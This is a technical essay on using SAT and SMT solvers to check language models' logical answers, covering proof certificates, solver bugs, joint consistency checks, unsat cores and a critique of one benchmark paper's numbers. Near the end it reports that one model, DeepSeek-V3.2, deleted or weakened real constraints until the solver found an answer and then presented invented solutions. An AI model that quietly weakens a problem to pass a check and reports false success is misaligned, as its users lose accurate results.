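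Linear arithmetic has its own hard cases. Suppose a job has 30 stages, and each stage can take one of two routes: up to 2 hours followed by up to 3, or up to 3 followed by up to 2. A person can see that each stage takes at most 5 hours, so the job takes at most 150. As Monniaux explains, a standard DPLL(T) solver only combines inequalities that already appear in the formulas, so it has to rule out more than a billion combinations of routes separately. If the script also states the 5-hour limit for each stage, which follows from the premises, the solver only has to add up those limits.

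### Checking a verdict without trusting the solver

Modern solvers are large programs, but a much smaller program can check their answers. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading SAT solvers Kissat and CaDiCaL as the product of decades of development, with code running to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

A sat answer needs only the substitution test described earlier. For a propositional unsat answer, the solver can write down the clauses it learned. In the LRAT proof format, the proof for Philipp's four clauses has two lines, with 1 standing for x:

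```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, "x", and lists clauses 1 and 2 as the reason. A checker assumes that x is false, finds that clause 1 forces y to be true, and sees clause 2 fail. The second line adds clause 6, which is empty and can never hold. The reason is that clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. The older DRAT format leaves out the reasons, so the checker has to search for them.

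Some LRAT checkers come with a machine-checked proof that they never accept a false refutation. The SAT Competition provides several verified checkers for its main track. Solvers' proofs can be long, though, and totaled more than 5 terabytes at the PB Competition (2026), a contest for constraints on weighted sums of true-or-false variables. Speed is less of a problem, since Philipp built a verified checker that handled proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes and was about as fast as the fastest unverified one.

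An unsat verdict is less trustworthy when the solver supplies no proof. For another part of the same contest, PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) warns that "An UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable". The organizers could check such an answer only by seeing whether another solver had found a solution.

An SMT proof has to cover both logic and arithmetic. For q3, it could look like this:

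| Step | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b − a ≥ 2 | P2 |
| 2 | b ≤ 12 | P3 |
| 3 | not r, or a ≥ 11 | P4 |
| 4 | r | the statement q3 |
| 5 | not (a ≥ 11), or not (b − a ≥ 2), or not (b ≤ 12) | Farkas multipliers 1, 1 and 1 |
| 6 | the empty clause | steps 4, 3, 1, 2 and 5, in that order |

The checker confirms step 5 by adding a ≥ 11, b − a ≥ 2 and −b ≥ −12, which gives 0 ≥ 1. It then checks step 6 as it would an LRAT line. Proofs for whole-number problems can also need steps that record rounding or a split into cases.

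### Wrong verdicts found by testing

Researchers look for solver bugs by generating many formulas and comparing the answers. A soundness bug is a wrong sat or unsat answer. An invalid-model bug is a correct sat answer with a witness that doesn't satisfy the formula.

*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a year of testing Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, by replacing operators in existing formulas with others of the same type. The developers confirmed 819 distinct bugs found this way. Of these, 184 were soundness bugs, including 27 in CVC4.

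*Once4All* (2025) describes a later campaign in which GPT-4 wrote programs to generate parts of the test formulas. About ten million tests of Z3 and cvc5 led to 45 bug reports, of which developers had confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Most were crashes, while only four were soundness bugs (three in Z3 and one in cvc5) and six were invalid models. Most affected only development versions, but three Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

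The drop from 184 soundness bugs to four doesn't measure how much safer the solvers became, because the campaigns used different methods and the second tested programs in which developers had already fixed many bugs. More recent findings suggest that the risk depends heavily on the kind of formula. In May 2026, *Satisfiability Modulo Extensional Constant Arrays (Extended Version)* (2026) reported 50 wrong Z3 answers, 31 sat and 19 unsat, on formulas that compare certain arrays (tables of values). Philipp found that Z3 gave wrong answers about finite sets in its default configuration, and about whole-number division under two unusual settings. By November 21, 2026, three days after receiving the reports, Z3's maintainers had closed all three reports, two of them with a fix.

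Unusual settings can also cause solvers to return wrong witnesses. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) reports 6,661 runs with wrong witnesses, clustered around a few options, during a search for faster solver options. The search checked every witness and rejected any configuration that failed.

The record for ordinary linear arithmetic is better. SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality_LinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), which covers problems combining linear arithmetic with equality reasoning, lists no errors for SMTInterpol or cvc5, which each solved about 1,800 of 1,936 problems. The competition can't detect every error, because under its 2026 rules an answer counts as correct if the true status is unknown and no reliable solver disagrees. Mistranslation is still a much greater danger for small scripts like the meeting example. In the ARc test described earlier, about one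 in 18 approvals was wrong even though three translations had to agree.

Running a second solver is an extra check that takes little work, but related solvers can share an error. Philipp found that Boolector and an older version of its successor, Bitwuzla, gave wrong answers because both interpreted the same SMT-LIB construct incorrectly.

Proof checkers have bugs too. The widely used checker drat-trim interpreted the leading zero in −010 as base-eight notation and read the number as −8, so it accepted a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. Another checker, lrat-check, accepted a proof that gave no reasons for the empty clause. Philipp's verified checkers rejected both proofs.

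### Proofs from SMT solvers in 2025 and 2026

Proof checking is less established for SMT solvers than for SAT solvers. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) describes five tracks, none of which requires proofs. The program Dolmen checks witnesses by substituting them into the constraints. The organizers accept an unsat core, a subset of the constraints that is itself unsatisfiable, if more of the other solvers answer unsat than sat on it.

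The solver cvc5 can write proofs in its own format, which had more than 662 rules in 2025. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that translates these proofs for the proof assistant Lean, whose small kernel checks every step. The tool supported around 200 of the rules, or about 30%. Another format, Alethe, has a widely used checker called Carcara. *PICID* (2025) notes that Carcara is not formally verified, although the proof assistant Isabelle can reconstruct Alethe proofs.

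In November 2026, Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, modify Z3 to write a certificate for each unsat answer that includes Farkas multipliers and rounding steps. The agents also wrote two verified checkers. Philipp tested the checkers on 3,726 queries that came from verifying 20 Rust programs. Both accepted the certificates for 3,710 queries, and a separate verified method confirmed the other 16. The whole check took about as long as the original verification.

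These results show that routine certification is practical, but not that it would work for every script. Philipp designed the format for this kind of query, and the programs included the checkers themselves. The checkers read only the part of SMT-LIB that the verification tool produces.

The three-query script raises a further problem because it adds and removes formulas with `push` and `pop`. *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* (Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues, 2024) found that even SAT solvers still lacked proof support for such sequences of queries, and proposed a format for it. In January 2026, SAtRes' *TACAS'26* announced a method that checks these proofs while several machines are still solving the problem.

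A solver can also produce a valid proof for the wrong query. Philipp found that a new proof-producing solver, Sundance, silently ignored `push` and `pop` and treated all the formulas in a script as one set. The three-query script asserts q1 in one place and its negation in another, so the combined set is contradictory regardless of the premises, and the solver could produce a valid proof of that contradiction. A label checker can avoid this by sending each query as a separate script and confirming that the proof starts from exactly the formulas in that script.

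## Checking several answers against one another

People usually ask more than one question about a contract or a schedule. Each answer of "entailed" or "contradicted" adds a commitment, and two answers that look reasonable separately can contradict each other. In a joint check, the solver tests whether the premises P and every commitment so far can all be true together. The commitment check described earlier is the same test applied to a single answer, and it misses most errors in a single label.

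### Adding one commitment at a time

The checker first confirms that P is satisfiable. It then adds each answer's commitment in turn, querying the solver after each addition. If the solver returns sat, the checker keeps the new commitment. If it returns unsat, the simplest response is to withdraw that commitment and change its label to "unknown".

Suppose that a model labels the five statements of the meeting example like this:

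| Model's answer | Commitment | Schedules still possible (a, b) | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| premises only | none | (9, 11), (9, 12), (10, 12) | sat |
| q1 entailed | b ≥ 11 | (9, 11), (9, 12), (10, 12) | sat |
| q2 contradicted | not (a ≥ 11) | (9, 11), (9, 12), (10, 12) | sat |
| q3 unknown | none | (9, 11), (9, 12), (10, 12) | sat |
| q4 entailed | a = 9 | (9, 11), (9, 12) | sat |
| q5 entailed | a = 10 | none | unsat |

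In SMT-LIB, the last two rows need only a few lines after the premises:

```
(push 1) (assert q4) (check-sat)   ; q4 labeled "entailed": sat
(push 1) (assert q5) (check-sat)   ; q5 labeled "entailed": unsat
(pop 1)                            ; withdraw q5, keep q4
```

The labels for q4 and q5 would each pass if checked alone, because the first meeting can start at 9 or at 10, but they contradict each other. The checker correctly changes q5 to "unknown", which makes the remaining commitments consistent. The joint check therefore found one of the model's three errors. It missed the wrong label for q4, and it could not test the wrong label for q3, which had no commitment.

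### Why correct labels cannot clash

If P is satisfiable, correct labels can never make it unsatisfiable. Take any assignment s that makes all of P true:

1. If "entailed" is the correct label for q, then q is true in every assignment that makes P true, so q is true in s.
2. If "contradicted" is correct, then not-q is true in s for the same reason.
3. "Unknown" adds no commitment.

So s satisfies P and all the commitments. This holds for every such s, which is why the correct labels for q1 and q2 left all three schedules in the table.

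A clash therefore shows that at least one label is wrong for the formulas the solver received. Either the model chose the wrong label, or someone mistranslated a premise or statement.

The same argument also identifies a wrong label. Suppose that P and the earlier commitments are still satisfiable together, even if some of those commitments are mistaken. Any assignment that satisfies them all satisfies P, so it also satisfies any new commitment that is correct. If the formulas are right, a label that turns sat into unsat must therefore be wrong, and changing it to "unknown" never removes a correct answer. The change may replace one wrong answer with another if the correct label was the opposite one. A repair that keeps the newest label and withdraws older ones is certain to keep an error.

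A consistent set of labels can still contain errors. Giving a definite label to an unknown statement rules out some schedules, but the solver detects the error only if no schedules remain. Whether it detects the error in q4 therefore depends on what else the user asks.

### Conflicts that no pair of answers reveals

Comparing answers two at a time is not enough. Suppose that a model labels three more statements "entailed", although the premises leave all of them open: the first meeting starts at 9, the second starts at 12, and they start exactly two hours apart. Any two of these can be true together:

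- With a = 9 and b = 12, the first two are true.
- With a = 9 and b = 11, the first and third are true.
- With a = 10 and b = 12, the second and third are true.

All three cannot be true, because 9 and 12 are three hours apart.

He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* that larger sets of claims can also be inconsistent as a whole even though every smaller subset is consistent. One of their constructions is like a ring of offices, each painted white or gray, where each pair of neighbors is labeled "same color" or "different colors". A walk once around the ring ends at the starting office, so the color must change an even number of times. If an odd number of the labels are "different colors", they cannot all be true, but removing any one makes the rest satisfiable, so a checker that tested any 99 labels from such a ring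 of 100 would find no contradiction.

### The safety of answering "unknown"

Like the single-label commitment check, the joint check passes a model that labels everything "unknown", as long as P is satisfiable. In the meeting example, such a model would mislabel q1, q2 and q3.

A model can score well on consistency by rarely giving a definite answer. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan asked four small open-weight models about both a statement and its negation on 204 FOLIO examples. Qwen2.5-3B almost never contradicted itself, but it gave a definite answer on only 7.4% of the examples. TinyLlama-1.1B gave one on 79.4% and violated the consistency rule on every example. A ranking by consistency alone would put Qwen first. Mohammad and Hasan recommend reporting how often a model gives a definite answer alongside any consistency score.

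The three solver queries from earlier do not have this weakness, because they also test "unknown". They make the joint check redundant, since labels that pass all three queries are correct for the formulas, and correct labels cannot contradict one another. The joint check needs about one solver run per definite answer, while the three queries need at most two per statement and one for P, so the saving is small. A joint check is more useful when nobody has written down a full set of premises, such as when a model answers from general knowledge. The only available test may then be whether its answers are consistent with each other and with some background rules.

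### How often answers contradict one another

*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven models accepted a set of premises in separate queries but denied a conclusion that follows from them in 17% to 58% of cases, depending on the depth and structure of the reasoning. Sampling repeatedly or reminding the model of the earlier premises roughly halved the rate for the best models; GPT-4's fell from 18.7% to 9.1%. *LogiConBench* (2026) also tests whether models can keep sets of statements consistent. On the hardest of its three tasks, the best of 14 leading models scored 34%.

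In *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, 18 models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 493 sets of related questions. The most consistent model, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets.

Ordinary mistakes may explain most of that gap, without any separate failure to keep answers coherent. The sets have about 3.9 questions each, so a model that answers 83% of questions correctly, with independent errors, would get about 49% of the sets entirely right, which is close to the measured 46.7%.

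Salla and colleagues conclude the opposite from their own experiment, that many failures are contradictions between answers "rather than isolated per-query errors". But by the proof above, when the formulas are right, every contradiction contains at least one label that is wrong by itself, so the two are not alternatives. The joint check can reveal some of those wrong labels.

### An experiment with 390 case files

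Salla and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of the joint check on the three labels. Their benchmark has 390 case files, each a set of premises with related questions:

- 120 relational cases, such as seating plans and assignments
- 100 temporal cases, such as event schedules
- 80 cases about policies and access rules
- 90 cases with deliberately incomplete information, such as diagnoses

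The SAT solver CaDiCaL handles the propositional cases and Z3 handles those with arithmetic. The evaluation covers eight open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, and applies the full set of methods to five of them.

Salla and colleagues score individual labels by accuracy and bundles of questions by several other measures, mainly the share of bundles whose commitments are jointly satisfiable at the end. Prefix consistency is the average share of steps at which the commitments so far are satisfiable. Revision cost is the number of commitments that must change to restore satisfiability. In the meeting example above, the model's original five labels are 40% accurate and inconsistent, with a prefix consistency of 0.8 (four steps out of five) and a revision cost of 1. Changing q5 to "unknown" raises accuracy only to 60% but gives perfect scores on all the bundle measures.

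They compared two versions of the joint check with three ordinary ways of answering. In the simpler version, a clash changes the newest label to "unknown". In the repair version, the model sees the conflicting commitments and proposes a revision, which the solver then tests. For DeepSeek-R1, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Consistent bundles | Prefix consistency | Revision cost | Running time |
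|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 2.75 |
| Joint check, fallback to "unknown" | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Joint check with repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.3 | 1.55 |

The other four models followed the same pattern. Their consistency rose from between 0.46 and 0.55 to between 0.80 and 0.86 with the simple check, and to between 0.88 and 0.92 with repair. Accuracy rose by one or two points with the check and by four or five with repair. Voting was one point more accurate than repair for all five models, but it barely improved consistency because it settles each question separately.

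Repair took a little over half as long as voting, but these are elapsed times, which don't measure total computation. One chain of step-by-step reasoning took 1.16 times as long as a direct answer, so 20 chains run one after another would take about 23 times as long. Voting took only 2.75 times as long, presumably because the samples ran in parallel. If so, the check saves far more computation over voting than the times in the table show. The solver adds little work, with one call per question and an average of about 0.3 more for repairs.

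Salla and colleagues describe a baseline in which the model sees its own earlier answers, as it would in an ordinary chat, but they don't include it in their results table. Comparing against this baseline would show how much of the benefit comes from the solver and how much a model could get just by rereading the conversation.

### Numbers that do not fit together

The direction of these results is believable, since a method that withdraws conflicting commitments should make answers more consistent, but the size of the effects is harder to trust.

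With the simple check, the five models score between 0.80 and 0.88 on consistency, although they should score perfectly. The checker starts from satisfiable premises and withdraws every commitment that causes a clash, so what remains should be satisfiable after every step. Salla and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. Some premises could have become unsatisfiable in translation, or timeouts could have been counted as inconsistent. They do mention one cause for the repair version, which gives up on a bundle if it would have to retract more than three earlier commitments.

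The reported share of "unknown" answers also changes too little. The simple check can change a label only to "unknown", and every bundle that becomes consistent needs at least one such change. In a second table, consistency rises by 0.30 for both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B. At about 5.1 questions per bundle, at least 0.30 / 5.1, or 6%, of all labels must have changed to "unknown". Yet the reported share rose only from 18% to 19% for DeepSeek-R1 and stayed at 17% for Qwen. Salla and colleagues cite this stability as evidence that their method does not gain consistency by abstaining, although the simple check can gain it only that way.

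The starting point also differs between the two tables. When DeepSeek-R1 answers directly, its accuracy is 0.80 in the first and 0.68 in the second, and its consistency is 0.56 in one and 0.62 in the other.

It follows from the proof that a bundle's revision cost, the number of changes in its smallest repair, cannot exceed its number of wrong labels. Changing every wrong label to "unknown" leaves only correct commitments, which cannot contradict one another. At an accuracy of 0.80 and 5.1 questions per bundle, the average revision cost should therefore be at most about 1.0, but the table gives 1.9. Mistranslated answers could raise this limit, but not to 1.9 at the error rate that Salla and colleagues found in a sample. An average of 1.9 is possible if it covers only inconsistent bundles, but then no value could be below 1, and the value for repair is 0.3.

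The paper gives two accounts of where the correct labels came from. It first states that solvers verified all the labels. It then describes three human annotators and a solver check on 50 of the 390 cases, which leaves agreement between annotators as the only assurance for the other 340. *Cross-Query Contradiction Benchmark* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026), the description published with the data, gives a third account, in which Z3 determined every label as a program generated the cases. This last account is the most reassuring for users of the benchmark, because the procedure it describes amounts to the three-query test.

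The published data also differ from the paper in size. The paper reports 2,450 bundles with an average of 5.1 questions each, but the data contain 390 bundles with 2,515 questions, or about 6.4 each. The 2,450 may be the number of questions, not bundles. With 6.4 questions per bundle, the minimum shift to "unknown" would be 4.7% instead of 6%, still far more than the reported change.

A more serious conflict comes from the mix of labels in the published data, where "unknown" is correct for 55% of the questions. A model that answers "unknown" at most 19% of the time must get at least 36% of the questions wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 0.64. Every reported accuracy is higher. The published files are a second version, so the experiments may have used a different mix, but then nobody can reproduce the results from the files alone.

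### Questions that ask what is possible

Some of the measured contradictions may come from the wording of the questions. Salla and colleagues illustrate their method with the question "Can Meeting A overlap Meeting B?" and treat the answer "entailed" as a commitment that the meetings do overlap. But a "yes" means only that an overlap is possible.

In the meeting example, someone could ask whether the first meeting can start at 9 and whether it can start at 10. The correct answer to both is yes. A system that records these answers as a = 9 and a = 10 will report a contradiction, and the fallback will withdraw one of the correct answers.

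In the published data, the correct label for the question "Can Charlie sit at position 3?" is "unknown", because Charlie sits there in some arrangements but not in others. A model that answers the literal question will say yes. That answer is marked wrong and recorded as a claim that Charlie sits there in every arrangement, which the model did not make. It is unclear how much this affects the baseline scores. Replacing the question with the statement "Charlie sits at position 3" would remove the ambiguity.

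### Reconciling answers by their weights

Falling back to "unknown" always discards the newest answer. Earlier systems were designed to choose more carefully which answers to keep. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built one such system, *BeliefBank*, around a question-answering model called Macaw. It takes no premises from a user. Macaw answers yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and the system compares the answers with 2,612 general rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail".

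Each answer has a weight based on the model's confidence, and each rule has a weight too. Z3 then solves a weighted MaxSAT problem by looking for the assignment that minimizes the total weight of the answers and rules it violates. In the meeting example, suppose that the premises must hold and that the model is 90% confident in a = 9 and 60% confident in a = 10. Rejecting a = 10 adds 0.6 to the total, compared with 0.9 for rejecting a = 9, so the solver keeps a = 9. This answer is still wrong, because the premises entail neither value.

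BeliefBank works better when many other answers support one of the conflicting answers. Macaw answered that a pine is a plant and also a vertebrate. It had also answered that a pine is a tree, so rejecting "plant" would have broken further rules, and the solver correctly rejected "vertebrate". By the end of the test, F1 (a score that combines missed and false "yes" answers) had risen from 69.3 to 85.8, and the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied had risen from 72.5% to 96.0%.

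The same mechanism can also overturn a correct answer. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linked these traits to cats, and together they outweighed the strong rule against a rat being a cat, so the system changed the answer to say that a rat is a cat. Kassner and colleagues also had to prevent a trivial solution. A rule of the form "if X, then Y" is never broken when X is false, so answering "no" to everything would have been consistent, much like answering "unknown" to everything in a joint check. They therefore added weaker rules in the opposite direction, for example that anything with a tail is a dog, a cat or another animal on a list.

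*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) presents ConCoRD, which avoids the slow work of writing thousands of rules by hand. Instead, a second language model estimates whether one answer entails or contradicts another. If the model being checked says that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but denies that a sparrow has feet, the solver may change the last answer based on these estimates. On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 score of Macaw-Large, the smaller of the two Macaw versions tested, from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. The larger version, Macaw-3B, improved by nearly as much.

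Mitchell and colleagues then replaced the estimated relations with BeliefBank's hand-checked rules. Macaw-Large's answers became slightly more consistent, at 0.934, but less correct, with an F1 score of only 0.862. ConCoRD also compares answers only in pairs, so it could not represent the three-way conflict between a 9 o'clock start, a 12 o'clock start and a two-hour gap.

*Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* extends the same idea. It proposes that the system output a certificate that the chosen answers are jointly satisfiable and report how much of the model's preference it gave up to make them so.

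### When a method enforces its own measure

A consistency score is informative about an uncorrected model. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of related events and tested whether the answers followed the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. On questions from prediction markets, violations of one rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error.

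Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that adjusts GPT-4o-mini's answers to fit a chosen rule better. The adjusted answers were more consistent with that rule, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules. A forecaster could pass several of the tests by answering 50% to everything. Consistency and accuracy probably go together in uncorrected models because both depend on how capable the model is in the subject, which adjusting the answers afterwards doesn't improve.

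BeliefBank's results over time also show that F1 can improve without a rise in consistency. After the first tenth of the questions, its consistency was 98.2% and its F1 score was 72.3, only about three points above the uncorrected model. Over the remaining questions, F1 rose by more than 13 points while consistency fell slightly.

The solver in Salla and colleagues' experiment enforces consistency, so the rise in the share of consistent bundles to 0.94 mainly confirms that the procedure ran. *LogicVault* describes a similar system that uses Z3 to check each answer against earlier ones, and its reported 78% drop in contradictions calls for the same caution. Accuracy is better evidence because the solver doesn't enforce it directly. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose two points with the simple check and five with repair, compared with four from step-by-step reasoning without a solver. The repair method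 in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, which finds contradictions with a language model instead of a solver, raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points across 17 models.

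## Finding the conflicting statements with unsat cores

When a joint check returns unsat, someone still has to find the mistake. A person can reread five labels and four premises, but not a policy of 1,467 rules like the one ARc translated. An unsat core narrows the search. It is a subset of the formulas that is unsatisfiable on its own, so at least one of its members has to change.

### Reading a core off the refutation

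Suppose that a model labels q3 "entailed", which commits it to r ("the projector is broken"). To get a core, the checker names every formula, turns on core production and asks for the core after an unsat answer:

```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
; the logic, declarations and premises P1 to P4, as before
(assert (! r :named label-q3))
(check-sat)         ; unsat
(get-unsat-core)    ; for example: (P2 P3 P4 label-q3)
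```

The solver collects the names of the formulas that its refutation used. The proof for q3 shown earlier used P2, P3, P4 and r but not P1, so P1 is not in the core.

Many solvers find unsat cores using assumptions. They give each formula a true-or-false switch, replacing P1 with "if s1, then P1", and then look for a solution with every switch on. If there is none, the solver derives a clause such as "not s2, or not s3, or not s4, or not s5", which means that those four switches cannot all be on. The formulas with those switches form the core. *UnSAT core extraction with assumption variables*, from the documentation of the Python constraint library CPMpy, gives an example with switches on x > y, y > z and z > x. Any two of these switches can be on together, but not all three.

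Arithmetic adds a step, because a propositional core extractor can't detect that a ≥ 11 contradicts P2 and P3. *Computing Small Unsatisfiable Cores in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2014) solves this by reusing the clauses that the SMT solver derived from arithmetic conflicts during its run. Adding these clauses to the original formulas makes the problem purely propositional, so an ordinary extractor can find the core.

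A core can also explain a correct label. P and not-q1 are unsatisfiable together, and the core is P1, P2 and not-q1, so "the second meeting starts at 11 or later" follows from the first two premises alone. If such a core leaves out the negated statement, the premises contradict each other and the label is vacuous. But a core that includes the negated statement doesn't prove that the premises are consistent, since there may be a separate core among the premises.

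### Why a core can be too large

A core is minimal if removing any member makes it satisfiable. Solvers don't guarantee this, because a correct refutation can take a detour through formulas it doesn't need. A solver could refute r like this:

1. P1 and P2 give b ≥ 11, and P3 gives b ≤ 12, so b is 11 or 12.
2. By P2, a is at most 9 in the first case and at most 10 in the second.
3. P4 and r require a ≥ 11, which contradicts both cases.

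This proof uses all five formulas, so the core is the whole set, although the conflict would remain without P1.

According to Z3's *Add note about minimized unsat cores to C API docs*, Z3 doesn't minimize cores unless the user turns on a setting, and minimizing takes extra work. In *getting a good unsat core with z3 logic qf bv*, the user dhrumeel complained that Z3 kept returning every named formula, while another solver, Yices, often found a much smaller core. Someone explained in reply that both solvers track the formulas used in their proofs, but the proofs can be quite different.

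A minimal core also may not be the smallest. In *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications*, Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of extracting cores from rules about sequences of events. The fastest method returned the smallest core in only about half the cases.

### Shrinking a core by deletion

Deletion filtering turns any core into a minimal one. The checker removes one formula at a time and queries the solver about the rest. If the rest is still unsatisfiable, the formula stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. For P1 to P4 with r, this takes five queries:

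| Formula removed | Formulas tested | Solver's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | P2, P3, P4, r | unsat | leave P1 out |
| P2 | P3, P4, r | sat: a = 11, b = 12, r true | put P2 back |
| P3 | P2, P4, r | sat: a = 11, b = 13, r true | put P3 back |
| P4 | P2, P3, r | sat: a = 9, b = 11, r true | put P4 back |
| r | P2, P3, P4 | sat: a = 9, b = 11, r false | put r back |

The result is P2, P3, P4 and r. The checker needs only one pass. It put P2 back because the other formulas were satisfiable without it, and removing more of those formulas later cannot make the rest unsatisfiable.

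If there are several minimal cores, the order of removal determines which one the checker finds. Suppose a model labels q2, q4 and q5 all "entailed", which commits it to a ≥ 11, a = 9 and a = 10, and the checker keeps the premises in place throughout. If the checker removes a ≥ 11 first, the other two still contradict each other, and it ends with the core a = 9 and a = 10. If it removes a = 9 first and a = 10 next, it ends with a ≥ 11 alone, which contradicts the premises.

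### Correction sets

A core is a set of formulas that cannot all be true. A correction set is a set of formulas whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, and it is minimal if removing only some of its members would not achieve this. For P1 to P4 with r, removing any one of P2, P3, P4 and r is enough. These four formulas therefore form the single core, and each of the four minimal correction sets contains one of them.

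With the three wrong labels, the checker has to break two cores, so it must withdraw a ≥ 11 and either a = 9 or a = 10. In general, a minimal correction set contains at least one member of every minimal core and no unnecessary members. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) states this rule in both directions, so one can also work out the cores from the correction sets. He et al. prove a version of the rule for repairing sets of natural-language claims.

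A checker can find a minimal correction set without computing any cores. The joint check with its fallback to "unknown" already finds one, using a procedure that *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) calls "grow". The commitments it sets aside form a minimal correction set because each contradicted commitments that the checker kept.

The set may still be larger than necessary. For example, the commitments might be a = 10, a = 9 and b = 11. If the first meeting is at 10, the second must be at 12, so a = 10 conflicts with both a = 9 and b = 11, which are compatible with each other. A checker that starts with a = 10 sets aside the other two commitments, while one that starts with a = 9 sets aside only a = 10.

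Removing a correction set restores consistency, but, as with any joint check, some of the remaining labels can still be wrong, such as the one behind a = 9. Changing as few labels as possible is therefore a questionable goal when several are wrong.

### What a core leaves open

A core doesn't show which of its members is wrong. In the running example, the label for r is wrong if P4 is a faithful translation. But suppose the organizer had written, "*Unless* the projector is broken, the first meeting starts at 11 or later." The first meeting cannot start that late, so the projector must be broken, and the model's label "entailed" is right. If the translator misreads "unless" as "if", the script contains the same P4, and the solver returns the same core. We can tell the two cases apart only by comparing the script with the original sentences.

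Real documents raise the same problem. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) translated 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood. One requires the software to stop the blood pump and raise an alarm if the venous pressure falls below a lower limit. The solver found this requirement redundant, and the core included another requirement, that the pressure always be at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit. Taken literally, the second requirement means that the alarm can never go off, but it may have been meant as an instruction for setting the limit. The core identified the right pair of sentences, but an engineer has to decide how to read them.

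The choice of which formulas can appear in a core also affects which errors it can help locate. Salla and colleagues define cores over the model's commitments only, with the premises fixed. Their core for the running example would be just r, whether the error is in the label or in the translation of P4. If the translation is wrong, a model that revises its labels based on this core will change a correct one. If the premises contradict each other, the minimal core over commitments is empty, which shows that the fault is not in the commitments. Naming the premises as well makes cores longer, but someone looking for a translation error needs to see which premises are involved.

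### Giving the core back to the model

Some systems show the core to a language model and ask for a repair, but they differ in what they have the model repair. *VERUS-LM* (2025) describes a system that treats contradictory background knowledge as a translation error and has the model correct its formulas. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), the core is instead used to explain why a travel request is impossible, and the model suggests changes to the request.

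In the repair version of Salla and colleagues' joint check, the model can change the newest label, weaken the formula for it or withdraw earlier answers in the core. They measured the value of the core by leaving it out. The averages for five models were:

| Version | Accuracy | Consistent bundles |
|---|---|---|
| No solver | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Joint check, fallback to "unknown" | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Repair without a core | 0.79 | 0.88 |
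| Repair with a core | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Repair with a core, newest label only | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Adding the core raised consistency by three points and accuracy by two, but even this small gain may not come entirely from the core. With the core, when the model could change only its newest label, consistency was 0.89. That is one point above repair without a core, which also only retried the newest label. The other two points appeared when the model could withdraw earlier answers. These figures come from the same experiment whose tables are inconsistent with each other, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence.

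### A core against a bare error message

In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) reports a much larger effect. Two open-weight models translated 77 constraint problems, such as map coloring, seating and duty rosters, into a logic programming language for the solver clingo. If the program had no solution, the model could revise it up to three times. One version of the system showed the model only a message that clingo had found no answer, while the other showed it a minimal core, which Sarkar computed by deletion filtering.

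Fourteen of the problems had no solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 presented an invented solution for 11 of them (79%) when given the bare message and for one (7%) when given the core. The bare message apparently led the model to delete or weaken real constraints until the solver found an answer, so the system wrongly reported the original problem as satisfiable. The same model invented no solutions when asked to solve the problems without a solver, so the repair loop had introduced these errors.

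The other model, Gemma 4 31B, invented no solutions with either message. Its overall accuracy was 89.6% with the core and 88.3% without, a difference of one problem. With step-by-step reasoning and no solver, it reached 98.7%. Almost all of its errors with the solver were on duty rosters, where it had trouble encoding rules about how many people must work each day. Minimal cores raised its score on the rosters from 0% to only 33.3%.

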